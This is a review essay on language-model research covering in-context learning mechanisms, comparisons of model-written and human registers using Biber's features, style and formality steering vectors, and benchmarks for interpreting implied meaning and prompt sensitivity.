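The weights depend partly on recency, as they do for Gao and Gao's readers. They also depend on how informative an example is. If the task is to give the past tense, "walk → walked" is more informative than "put → put", which could equally be an example of copying. In one set of ten-example prompts, the three unambiguous examples received 61% of the attention given to examples, but only 32% when the researchers stopped the examples from exchanging information. The model seems to use the other examples to identify the most informative ones.

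This differs from Gao and Gao's circuit, where the readers select examples that resemble the new sentence. The tasks probably explain the difference. A model can already form the past tense, so the examples only have to identify the task. But the model has to get the meaning of "foo" from them.

### Recognizing a source or copying its patterns

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports a similar division in two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence came from one of K sources, and K stayed fixed during training. Each source was a table of probabilities for which of ten symbols follows each symbol.

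With few sources, the models memorized them. The first layer collected pairs of neighbouring symbols, and the second pooled these into a vector that identified the source. The last part of the network used this vector to recall which symbol was likely to come next. With many sources, the models developed induction heads and counted which symbols had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Recognizing a source takes less text than counting, but only counting works on sources the model has never seen. With an intermediate number of sources, a model first learned to count and later switched to memorizing, so it got worse on new sources as training continued.

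Eliciting a familiar genre such as a lease probably works more like recognition, while an unusual house style that appears only in the prompt would presumably require more copying. The comparison with Gibson and colleagues' sources is loose, since genres blend into each other and those sources don't, and a large model could use both mechanisms at once.

### From short answers to a style or genre

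Most of the evidence about these vectors comes from tasks with answers of a word or less. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) still uses only items with single-token answers, in templates such as "The past tense of X is". Writing a news report requires hundreds of suitable choices, and no single word shows whether the report has succeeded.

Some evidence suggests that a vector can influence longer text. Todd and colleagues' English-to-French vector sometimes made GPT-J translate a whole sentence after the requested word, although they added the vector at every new token. A style might also continue on its own once it has started, as in the legal example, but the effect of Kwon's steering wore off in longer replies.

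A fixed vector may be too simple for longer output anyway. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact description of what examples do to an attention head's output u:

u = w·u′ + b

Here u′ is what the head's output would be if it did not attend to the examples, w is the share of attention that stays on the rest of the text, and b is the examples' contribution to the output. Adding a fixed vector imitates only b. Xiong and colleagues averaged both w and b over several inputs and applied them throughout the new prompt and at every generated token. Because w multiplies u′, the effect depends on what the model is currently processing. Across four models and eight tasks, including maths problems with written reasoning, this method worked better overall than earlier ways of replacing examples. It seems more promising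 for style than a fixed vector because writing in a style also requires choices that fit the content, but maths problems are a poor test of style.

A genre also combines several requirements, such as a news report's headline, detached tone and attributed quotations. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tend to work only at the colon just before an answer, and that they capture only part of a task made up of independent subtasks. An essay has no such marker before each sentence, so one vector taken at the start may miss much of what makes the text fit its genre.

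*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), a human evaluation, uses more realistic writing tasks, such as inventing a fairy tale, writing a letter to one's parents and retelling a famous film scene from a fish's perspective. But steering such text successfully wouldn't show that sample texts work in the same way. To test that, researchers would need to take the vector from the heads that carry information from the samples, then check whether blocking those heads weakens the style.

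People also often ask for a genre without giving examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared function vectors from instructions with function vectors from examples. Accuracy fell when the researchers selected heads using one kind of prompt and took those heads' outputs from the other. Some heads that mattered for instructions contributed little with examples. The instruction "Write a news report" may therefore work partly through heads that contribute little when the prompt contains three sample reports.

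## How closely prompted text matches a target register

A model asked for a news report usually produces text that looks like one, with a headline and a few quotations. It is harder to tell by reading whether the text uses pronouns, past tenses and long nouns as often as reporters do, so linguists count these features.

### Counting the features of a register

In 1988, Douglas Biber published a list of 67 lexical and grammatical features that a program can count in an English text. They include pronouns, tenses, contractions and "private" verbs, such as "think" and "know", which describe what goes on in somebody's mind. They also include nominalizations, which *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) identifies by the endings -tion, -ment, -ness and -ity.

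The table counts a few features in two invented sentences of twelve words each. The conversational one is "I think you're right, but I don't know why he'd do it." The academic one is "The evaluation of statistical models requires careful consideration of potential measurement error."

| Feature | Conversational | Academic |
|---|---|---|
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0 |
| Contractions | 3 | 0 |
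| Private verbs | 2 | 0 |
| Nominalizations | 0 | 3 |
| Other nouns | 0 | 2 |
| Adjectives before a noun | 0 | 3 |
| Prepositions | 0 | 2 |

The words in the academic sentence are also more than twice as long on average.

Linguistic features that serve the same purpose tend to occur together. Biber found six such patterns across 23 registers and called them dimensions. The first runs from "involved" text, such as conversation, to "informational" text, such as academic prose. The others concern narrative, references that depend on the situation ("outdoors", "soon"), persuasion, abstract information, and details that people add as they speak.

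A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature counts, with each count measured in standard deviations from the average. On the first dimension, contractions have a weight of 0.90 and nouns a weight of −0.80. If a text's contraction count is one standard deviation above average and its noun count is one below, these two features add 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70 to its score, moving it towards the involved end.

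### Comparing two collections of texts

One news report can differ from the average for good reasons, so Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, compared whole collections of human and model texts. They treated each text as a point with 67 coordinates, one per feature, and defined the similarity of two texts x and y as

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

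This equals 1 for texts with identical counts and approaches 0 for very different ones. The constant σ, which they set from the typical distance between texts, controls how quickly it falls. Their measure of distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares average similarities:

MMD² = (human with human) + (model with model) − 2 × (human with model)

Suppose there is only one feature and σ is 1. Two human texts score −1 and 1 on it, and two model texts both score 0. Both groups average 0, but MMD² is about 0.35, because the average similarity is about 0.57 among the human texts (counting each text's similarity to itself), 1 among the model texts, and 0.61 between the two groups. A model therefore can't get a perfect score by writing the average text every time.

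Two collections of human texts also differ a little by chance. To measure this, the researchers repeatedly drew two separate sets of human texts from the same register and calculated the MMD² between them. With 600 texts per set, the upper limit of the 95% range was about 0.0025 in every register.

### Seven models and five registers

Nieth and colleagues tested seven open models trained to follow instructions, with 8 to 70 billion parameters: two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, and Apertus 70B. The prompts described the situation behind each human text without quoting it. For news, the researchers told the model it was a writer for a British newspaper and gave it a short summary of the story. The human texts all predate ChatGPT, and the researchers cut every text to about 400 words.

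| Register | Human texts | Information in the prompt | Closest to human text | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcribed recordings | Speakers, setting and topics | Qwen | 98.8% |
| Academic writing | Introductions to language-technology papers | Title and abstract | Apertus | 95.1% |
| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Title and headline | Apertus | 92.0% |
| Stories | Posts on a Reddit writing forum | Another user's story idea | Qwen | 92.3% |
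| News | BBC articles | One-sentence summary | Qwen | 95.4% |

Every model was further from human text than the baseline in every register. With 600 texts per collection, even a small difference could exceed that baseline. The last column gives a better idea of the size of the gap by showing how often a simple linear classifier, using only the 67 features, could tell whether a single text came from a person or a model. Guessing would give 50%. A difference that a classifier detects may still not bother a reader.

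Conversation was the hardest register relative to the baseline, and all seven models wrote dialogue that was less involved than real talk. This may be partly because the prompt was to write a conversation. The models may have produced dialogue like that in a novel or a play, which is a reasonable response to the prompt but a different register from the transcripts of people chatting at home that the researchers measured.

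Larger models were not consistently closer to human text. Qwen3-8B did well in nearly every register, and models from the same family resembled each other even when their sizes differed greatly. This suggests that training matters more than size within this range, but the families differ in too many ways for the experiment to show which part of training is responsible. Apertus received fewer instruction-tuning examples than Llama 3.3 70B and was closer to human text in every register except conversation. But the Qwen models were often the closest even though they were trained partly on synthetic text and the outputs of other models, so such data doesn't necessarily make a model's style less human.

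In nearly every case, the models used more nominalizations, more adjectives before nouns and longer words than people did. They also used more present participial clauses, such as "leaning on the counter" in "Leaning on the counter, she read the note." One story idea was about how a Jeep had ended up in a rooftop office. The excerpt from a person's story had two adjectives before nouns and no present participial clauses. Gemma 3 12B's excerpt had ten such adjectives and described the narrator's brain as a finely tuned engine that now felt like a rusty tricycle.

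Model texts also varied less than human texts in every register except conversation, where they varied more. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study of news writing, where human writers differed more from each other than from any of the models. A model can therefore produce a plausible news report every time without reproducing the range of ways reporters write.

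### Adding examples and rewording the prompt

Nieth and colleagues also put one to three human texts from the same register into the prompt, each with its own description of the situation. These examples usually made little difference. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose stories and news were far from human text without examples and much closer with them. For conversation, one example helped this model more than two or three did. No model reached the human baseline with three examples.

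To test the effect of wording, they wrote four more versions of the conversation prompt that differed in order, tone and phrasing. The distances changed, particularly for the smaller models, but the ranking of the models stayed the same, and the correlation between any two versions across models was at least 0.985. This suggests that the comparison between models is reliable, but it doesn't show that wording has no effect on the text. The new versions asked for the same thing in different words, and none of the published wordings told the model to include, for example, hesitations or unfinished sentences.

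The main prompts required each reply to begin with "Certainly, here is my answer:", a phrase typical of chatbots. This may have made it harder for the models to match the target register. If a prompt acts as evidence about what kind of text comes next, that opening makes the assistant's usual style more likely.

### Giving the model a passage to continue

A sample passage shows the model features of the register that it would have to infer from a description. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave models about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author had written next. Their main collection started with 12,000 texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, speech and scripts.

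The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and two sizes of Llama 3, with each Llama model in both a base version, trained only to predict text, and a version also trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors and nominalizations 2.1 times as often. The instruction-tuned Llama models showed similar patterns, while the base models used most features at rates much closer to human ones. Larger models were again no closer to human rates than smaller ones.

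Word choice followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "tapestry" more than 150 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Such words stand out in a television script or a research article, though not in fiction.

A simple classifier distinguished a Llama base model's text from human text with only about 75% accuracy, but its accuracy was usually above 90% for the instruction-tuned models. However, matching human feature rates doesn't make a text good. One text by the smaller base model repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times.

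Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models, using published British texts. They measured how far each model's continuations shifted on average along Biber's six dimensions, compared with the difference between the two parts of the human texts. For the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1, the overall shift was about as small as the difference between the human parts, so a model can match the average style of a passage. This test is easier than Nieth and colleagues' because it compares only averages, so a model could pass even if its texts were too similar to one another.

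The instruction-tuned version of the same model failed completely on some texts and gave them nearly identical scores. In GPT-3.5, instruction tuning changed fiction the most and left news and academic writing fairly stable. Most models' writing shifted from involved towards informational. The models performed worst on the dimension for situation-dependent references. Milička and colleagues label the ends of that dimension the opposite way from Biber's published weights, so the direction of the shift on it is uncertain.

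When Milička and colleagues used ChatGPT's long standard instructions instead of a short request to continue the text, GPT-3.5's style changed so much that its output resembled GPT-4's more than what it had written with the short request. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, had no systematic effect. All the models did worse in Czech than in English, and the best Czech result was roughly as far from human text as the worst English ones.

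None of these studies compared the same models' output from a description and from a passage, so they can't show how much a passage helps. They do suggest that the prompt isn't the main cause of the models' habits, because instruction-tuned models overuse participial clauses and nominalizations whether the prompt describes the target register or includes 500 words of it. A chatbot's strong default character therefore seems to include an informational style that even a long passage doesn't fully overcome.

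Imitating an individual may be harder still. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models struggled to reproduce an ordinary person's style even when given several samples of that person's writing and a summary of what to say next.

### Features for informal language inside a model

If a model has a strong default style, researchers may be able to change it by intervening on the hidden states directly. One way to find what to change is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. In the form that *LangFIR* (2026) sets out, it calculates

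f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the hidden state, and f lists the activity of each dictionary entry, or feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the features' vectors, each multiplied by its activity. If only two features are active, with activities 3 and 1 and vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2), the reconstruction is (3, 2) plus the constant b_dec. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token. Researchers then try to infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

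Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used an existing autoencoder with 131,072 features to look for informal register in Gemma-2-9B. They collected 8,621 uses of words with both a literal and a slang sense, in English, Hebrew and Russian. In English, for example, "fire" can refer to the blaze in London or to a brilliant film. Because the word is the same, a feature that separates the two uses must respond to the context. They scored each feature by

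Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

One feature was active on 59.9% of the English slang tokens and 7.8% of the literal ones, a difference (Δ) of 52.1 percentage points. The researchers listed the top 100 features for each language at layer 20. Ten features appeared on all three lists, while 210 appeared on only one. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the three lists never had more than seven features in common. The model therefore seems to represent slang mostly through language-specific features, with a small set shared across languages.

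They then steered the model with the average of the vectors for the ten shared features while it completed sentences such as "In my opinion, the movie was". They did this in nine languages, six of which had not been used to find the features. In those six, the average formality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.55 with the strongest steering towards formal text to 0.25 with the strongest steering towards informal text. In a separate test with English and German, vectors made from random features had almost no effect on formality. About 10% of the completions in the main experiment switched to another language, usually English.

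GPT-4o-mini gave the formality scores. To check them, fluent speakers rated 30 completions in each of four languages. Their ratings correlated with the model's scores at 0.80 in German and 0.77 in English, but only 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Nobody checked the scores for Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian or Amharic, so the evidence for those languages is weaker than for English and German.

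It is also somewhat unclear what the shared features represent. Slang uses of words like "fire" and "sick" often express enthusiasm, and two of the features promote "awesome" and "coolest" as well as "dudes". Kialy and colleagues accept that register and meaning can't be separated cleanly here. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns more generally that a label may describe when a feature is active rather than what it causes. The steering results partly address this concern by showing that the features affect formality, but they don't show that prompting for casual text works through the same features.

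Prompting may still be the better tool in practice. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that better labels made steering with sparse autoencoders much more effective than an earlier evaluation had suggested, but steering fell short of prompting on the same benchmark. Kialy and colleagues also measured formality as a whole, not Biber's features, so it's unclear whether their vector would make a model's conversations more like real ones or just add slang.

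### Turning a style vector into a prompt

Many styles are harder to name in a prompt than informality. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, trained a system to write the prompt from a sample of the style. The system starts with a style vector, a text embedding from a model trained to place texts by the same author close together. Because an author writes about many topics, this training favours style over subject matter.

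To create training data, Kim and Jurgens compiled 1,010 style instructions, such as "Use short, punchy words", with the help of GPT-4o. They had three language models answer questions while following combinations of up to ten instructions, which produced 1.8 million answers. They then trained a small network to convert an answer's style vector into 20 token embeddings. A language model with fixed weights took those embeddings as input and generated the instructions. One typical output lists a poetic, descriptive style and repeated words at the beginnings of sentences.

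This system recovered the original instructions much better than a language model that read the text and described its style. Some of those descriptions matched the original instructions less well than randomly chosen instructions did. That comparison is a little unfair, since the random instructions had the same format as the original ones. A Qwen model judged how well the instructions matched. Two measures that didn't use a judge, one of shared words and one of similar meaning, gave the same overall result.

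A more useful test is whether the recovered prompt reproduces the style. Kim and Jurgens used each prompt to generate an answer to a different question, then measured the distance between the style vectors of the original text and the new answer. They report improvements of 12.9% over other methods for model-written samples and 26.1% for human-written ones. The scoring used the same kind of vector that produced the prompts, which could have favoured their system, but two other style models showed the same trend.

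The human-written samples were all answers from question-and-answer websites, so the method may work less well for news or fiction. The result also shows only that the generated text moved closer to the sample. Comparing the remaining distance with the usual distance between two answers by the same person would make the result easier to interpret, and would serve the same purpose as Nieth and colleagues' human baseline. Kim and Jurgens's map of the style vectors agrees with the feature counts, placing the models' default style near "Use professional language only" and the human answers near short, punchy words.

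### Steering towards figurative language

Some kinds of text, such as satire, also depend on saying one thing and meaning another. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, tried to steer four models towards metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm. They asked the models to continue plain image captions, without instructions about style. For each figure of speech, they steered with the difference of means between figurative examples and literal captions.

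The vectors often worked in languages other than the one they came from. Across 408 combinations of model, languages and figure of speech, steering raised the share of outputs with the intended figure from 12.1% to 20.4%. A vector averaged from several other languages often worked as well as one from the language itself. Removing the part of a language's vector that pointed in this shared direction weakened steering in all 24 comparisons.

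The gain varied widely across the four figures of speech, at 17.2 percentage points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm. Metaphors and idioms often use familiar phrases, such as "the heart of the home" for a kitchen. Irony and sarcasm depend more on a speaker's attitude to a situation, and a single vector seems to do little to create that attitude. The captions may have made this harder, since a scene such as a man on a skateboard gives little reason for sarcasm.

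A DeepSeek model judged whether each output contained the intended figure. One person, who couldn't see the model's labels, checked 800 outputs in English and Chinese and agreed with it 93.5% of the time. Most outputs contained no irony or sarcasm, so a judge could often agree with the person just by marking the figure absent every time. F1, a stricter measure that gives no credit for correctly labelling those outputs, was 87.9%. The audit covered only one model and two of the six languages.

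The literal captions also differ from the figurative examples in genre, so the vectors may partly push the model away from writing captions. Average gains remained when the researchers used other literal texts, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Vectors for other figures of speech also raised the rate of the intended figure on average, so part of the effect isn't specific to a single figure.

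In Bengali, the only language for which Liu and colleagues discuss the comparison, an explicit instruction worked better than steering with Bengali examples. Steering produced the intended figure 2.9% of the time in Qwen3-8B and 20.6% in Ministral-3-8B, while the instruction produced it 20.8% and 61.1% of the time.

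## Whether prompting improves the interpretation of implied meaning

When Ruis and colleagues tested language models on exchanges like the one about the gloves, most did little better than guessing. The test has 600 exchanges in which a reply implies yes or no, so guessing gives 50%. It covered four groups of models. Base models had learned only to predict text, and a second group had extra training on dialogue. Developers had trained the other two groups to follow instructions. For one of these, annotators wrote a single instruction for each dataset, and for the other, they wrote a new instruction for each example. These are the scores of five of the models, in percent:

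| Training | Model | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | GPT-3 | 57.7 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| Dialogue | BlenderBot | 53.4 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| One instruction per dataset | Flan-T5 | 60.8 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| One instruction per example | Cohere-command | 60.2 | 72.8 | 75.4 |
| One instruction per example | GPT-4 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.0 |

People averaged 86.2%. The best evidence that the training method mattered comes from Cohere, which made its command model by fine-tuning a base model of the same size. With five examples in the prompt, the base model scored 65.1%, ten points below the fine-tuned one. The companies published little about this training, so it isn't certain that the separate instructions caused the improvement.

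Cohere-command gained 12.6 points from a single example. Ruis and colleagues doubted that one example could teach a model pragmatics, so they repeated the test with random labels on the examples. Cohere-command still scored 72.0% with one randomly labeled example. It seems to have learned little from the example except that it should answer yes or no. Base models did learn something from the labels, since random labels in five-example prompts lowered GPT-3's score by 4.0 points and the score of Cohere's base model by 4.6.

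Examples with written reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy to 86.5%, level with the human average. The improvement was largest for implicatures that depend heavily on context. GPT-4 got 72.0% of these right with 30 ordinary examples and 81.6% with five that included reasoning, compared with 83.2% for people. In one exchange, a speaker asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is one. GPT-4 got this wrong with all six wordings of the ordinary prompt, but right with five of the six once it reasoned. Its reasoning was often Gricean. Several answers included the step that the reply had to be relevant because the speaker was cooperative, which GPT-4 probably copied from the examples. Examples with reasoning didn't help every model. The accuracy of text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model, fell from 74.5% to 67.3%.

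### Results in 2026

Many current models reason before answering without needing examples to follow. Kou and colleagues used exchanges from the same yes-or-no dataset to compare models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised accuracy by 6.5 points in Qwen3-8B, and high effort raised it by 6.2 points in GPT-5, though both margins of error include zero. The gain was 26 points in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but that model normally reasons before every answer, so making it answer immediately may have lowered its accuracy.

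Models still do worse than people on harder material. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, found that the strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people on what "some" implies and on implied causes in news articles, but that models struggled to beat random guessing on implicatures from recorded phone conversations. For example, one speaker says "We're close to the golf course", implying that they golf near home. There are only 50 such items, and the implied belief is always the right answer, so a model that tends to reject whatever a speaker leaves unstated would score below chance.

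The same researchers tested whether models detect when a speaker cancels an implicature, for example by adding "Unfortunately the house is taking up time." A model passed if the probability it assigned to the implied belief fell at all. Qwen3-32B did worse than people on this lenient test, even with thinking enabled and the belief explicitly denied.

### Putting a theory of pragmatics in the prompt

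Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, put a summary of Grice's theory or relevance theory into the prompt and told models to reason using that theory. They tested the models on 520 multiple-choice questions from PragMega, a set covering irony, metaphor, indirect requests, broken maxims and polite deceits. In one question, a father whose children are fighting in the back of the car says "Oh, it is so pleasant here", and the model has to choose what he meant.

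The baselines were a prompt that allowed only the answer and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Another prompt named Grice's theory without explaining it. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Grice, summary | Relevance theory, summary | Grice, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 87.7 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.6 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 77.9 | 72.3 |
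| phi-4 | 78.1 | 77.5 | 87.7 | 86.7 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.7 | 69.6 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 61.2 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1 | 59.2 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 63.5 |

Step-by-step reasoning is the fairer baseline, because the theory prompts also ask for written reasoning. The summary of Grice raised every model's score by 4.8 to 10.2 points over that baseline. The relevance theory prompt helped most models by similar amounts but left Llama-3.1-8B 1.7 points below its answer-only score, a difference of only about nine questions that could be due to chance.

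Accuracy fell more on some kinds of question. Prompting with relevance theory lowered Llama's accuracy on broken maxims from 52% to 37%. Prompting with Grice's theory lowered accuracy on deceits from 77% to 66% in Llama and from 82% to 72% in Qwen2.5-7B. In one deceit, Henry switches off the television, picks up a textbook and tells his mother he has been reading. Both models also did worse on deceits with relevance theory, which doesn't assume that speakers cooperate, and with plain step-by-step reasoning. Grice's assumption of cooperation suits a speaker like Henry badly, but it may not be the whole explanation for the drop. Small models may lose track of the situation when they reason at length about a liar.

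Sato and colleagues also tried theories that should not help. Telling GPT-4o to think in line with graph theory gave 84.0%, below ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Naming an invented "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory" gave 90.0%, almost the same as naming Grice's theory. The model can't have learned an invented theory, so the word "pragmatic" may have been enough of a hint. The content of the theory summaries evidently helped too, since explaining Grice's theory scored about 4 points higher than just naming it in GPT-4o and 8 points higher in phi-4.

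It is less clear what in the summary helped. The summary states that after an apparent breach of a maxim, the speaker "must mean something more or different than the literal meaning". Most of the questions have non-literal answers, so a model could do better just by avoiding the literal option. The test would need matching remarks that speakers mean literally to rule this out, such as a father calling the car pleasant while his children sleep. The car-wash questions in which the constraint no longer applies serve the same purpose.

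### The same question in different contexts

"Have you done your homework?" can mean "stop playing" when a stern father asks his daughter while she is gaming, or "I haven't finished mine" when a panicked student asks her classmates. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) is a benchmark built from 300 everyday questions, each with several contexts, most of them written by GPT-4o. The model has to choose among five meanings, and the wrong options are what the question would mean in other contexts or with no context.

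A model can sometimes solve a single fixed exchange from familiar wording. GPT-4 got 65.5% of Ruis and colleagues' exchanges right from the reply alone, partly because some replies, such as "Do fish swim?", mean yes after almost any question. A better test of inference puts one question in five contexts with the same five options, and each context makes a different option correct. A model that ignores the context will give the same answer every time and get one in five right.

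A model could still match the context to an option without considering the question. If the context mentions a sheepish expression, for example, an apology looks likely whatever the speaker asks. Withholding the question would show how well this strategy works.

Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, then selected 400 hard ones. People averaged 88% on these, and the best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%. (The paper's introduction gives 76% for GPT-4o, but the detailed results give 62%.) The selection exaggerates the gap between people and models. Because annotators had to agree on each item, their average could hardly fall below 80%, and some items counted as hard because models disagreed with people about them. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier.

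When the models erred, they often inferred too much. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but one model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

Asking for an explanation before the answer changed most models' scores by three points or less. Arai and Ren also tried telling models to interpret speakers charitably, to ignore irrelevant details, or to consider the literal question before the context and the speaker's intent. Across all 819 items, structured prompts raised GPT-5-mini from 71% to 81% and GPT-5-nano from 41% to 73%, but hardly affected larger models.

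The starting score for GPT-5-nano looks wrong. The model got 45% of the 400 hard items right in the main test, so a score of 41% overall would mean about 37% on the easier ones. The prompt required a strict output format, and the model may have lost points by failing to follow it. If so, part of its 32-point gain does not come from interpreting implied meaning better.

### Replies that people rated

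Choosing the right interpretation is useful only if it leads to a better reply. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, wrote 30 messages that each implied a wish for information, a wish for guidance, or a feeling that called for acknowledgment. Five models replied to each message, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that defined the relevant kind of intent. Each of 84 participants rated 20 of the replies on five-point scales.

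The added definition improved ratings of relevance and quality. Relevance rose by 0.36 points for messages that expressed a feeling, 0.25 for those that implied a wish for guidance and 0.21 for those that implied a wish for information, though the last gain was not statistically significant. A second group preferred the replies written with the definition in 67.6% of 290 comparisons. This figure doesn't apply to replies in general, because Hota and Jokinen chose the ten pairs from cases where the earlier ratings had differed by more than two points.

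The prompt included a definition that gave the model part of the answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether prompting helps a model infer intent. If the definition helped by supplying missing information, the models that were worst at identifying intent should have gained most. In a separate test, GPT-4o chose the same kind of intent as most people for 26 of the 30 messages, while GPT-3.5 did so for only 10, no better than guessing. Yet the benefit of the definition didn't differ detectably between models. The study may have been too small to show a difference, or the definition may have helped mainly by showing the models what sort of reply to write. Giving models the wrong definition would help distinguish these explanations.

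### Choosing a clue for a listener

A speaker also has to predict what a listener will infer. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Same Wavelength?* with a game in which one player gives a clue to a number on a scale between two opposites. If 0 is hot and 100 is cold, "early winter" might be a clue for 70. People's guesses for that clue averaged 76.3.

Large models guessed nearly as accurately as people without written reasoning. They were worse at giving clues, so the researchers made the model consider how a listener would interpret each one. This follows the Rational Speech Act framework, which treats communication as speakers and listeners reasoning about each other. For a target s and a possible clue u,

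P(choose u) ∝ P(model suggests u for s) × P(listener guesses s from u)

Suppose the target is 70, and the model assigns probability 0.6 to the clue "winter" and 0.2 to "early winter". If a listener would guess 70 with probability 0.05 from "winter" and 0.30 from "early winter", multiplying the two probabilities for each clue gives 0.03 and 0.06. This makes "early winter" twice as likely as "winter".

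Human listeners' average error with Qwen3-32B's clues fell from 15.5 points to 11.9. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced it only to 14.2, and combining the two methods reduced it to 11.6. Error was lowest, at 9.0, with clues written by people. When Qwen3-32B was also the listener, it did better with its own best clues than with people's, so a model's accuracy as a listener is a poor guide to how well clues work for humans.

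The same framework didn't significantly improve the models' guesses. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models were too confident for the calculation to change much, and that they may already do something similar when they interpret a clue.

### Telling the explanations apart

A prompt can improve interpretation by supplying information the model lacked, by changing how it has to answer, or by leading it to use what it already encodes. These explanations predict different results in three kinds of test:

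| Test | Missing information | Answer format | Better use of what the model encodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the added information wrong but keep the layout | The gain disappears | The gain remains | Could go either way |
| Score the answers in another way | The gain remains | The gain shrinks or disappears | The gain remains |
| Probe the hidden states under the original prompt | The probe fails | The probe succeeds | The probe succeeds |

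Ruis and colleagues' random labels are an example of the first test. They also showed how much format can matter. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 got 71.3% right when they compared its probabilities for yes and no. When they put both versions of each exchange in one prompt and asked which was coherent, it scored between 48.9% and 59.3%, depending on how it had to name its choice. This difference is larger than any gain from the theory prompts.

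A comparison that changes several things at once can't show which of them caused a difference in accuracy. *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (Kang, 2026) found that models' written answers were more accurate than choices based on surprisal. But the written answers came from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the surprisal scores came from two much older and smaller models. The instructions for the written answers also explained the difference between literal and implied meaning.

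Kou and colleagues' design is cleaner because it varies only the amount of thinking, which gives the model no new information. They also tested whether the answer format mattered by replacing the yes-or-no question with a three-way choice. Thinking made Claude Sonnet 4.6 read "some" as "not all" 21.2 points more often with the yes-or-no question, but 5.1 points less often with the three-way choice. The three-way version also asked a slightly different question, which could explain some of the change.

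They also got better answers from two 8-billion-parameter models by stopping their reasoning early. When the models answered after 128 tokens of reasoning instead of finishing, accuracy improved on sentences where "some" was true but misleading, and it did not fall on literal questions. The models had reached the better interpretation, then abandoned it as they kept reasoning. Qiu and colleagues' clue-giving method provides similar evidence that models can make better use of existing abilities, since Qwen3-32B improved by applying its own skill at interpreting clues.

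None of these experiments examined hidden states. A direct test could involve training a probe to tell an implied yes from an implied no under a plain prompt, then applying it to new exchanges that the model gets wrong. If the probe classifies many of these correctly and adding a summary of Grice corrects the model's answers, the summary probably helps the model use what it already encodes. If the probe succeeds only with the summary, the summary has probably changed what the model computes about the exchange, although a probe can also fail when the information is there.

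## How much results depend on the wording, order and choice of examples

Adding a summary of Grice's theory to a prompt can raise a model's accuracy by several points, but so can a trivial change of wording. To judge a prompt, researchers therefore need to know how reliable its result is. Reliability consists of the model's average performance over the prompts a reasonable person might write for a task and how much its performance varies across them.

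Suppose five paraphrases of a prompt score 82, 78, 61, 80 and 79%. The mean is 76% and the range is 21 points. A researcher who tried only one paraphrase could report a score as low as 61% or as high as 82%. Testing only one paraphrase can also make comparisons between models misleading. A second model that scored 77% with every paraphrase would have a higher mean than the first, yet it would score lower on four of the five paraphrases.

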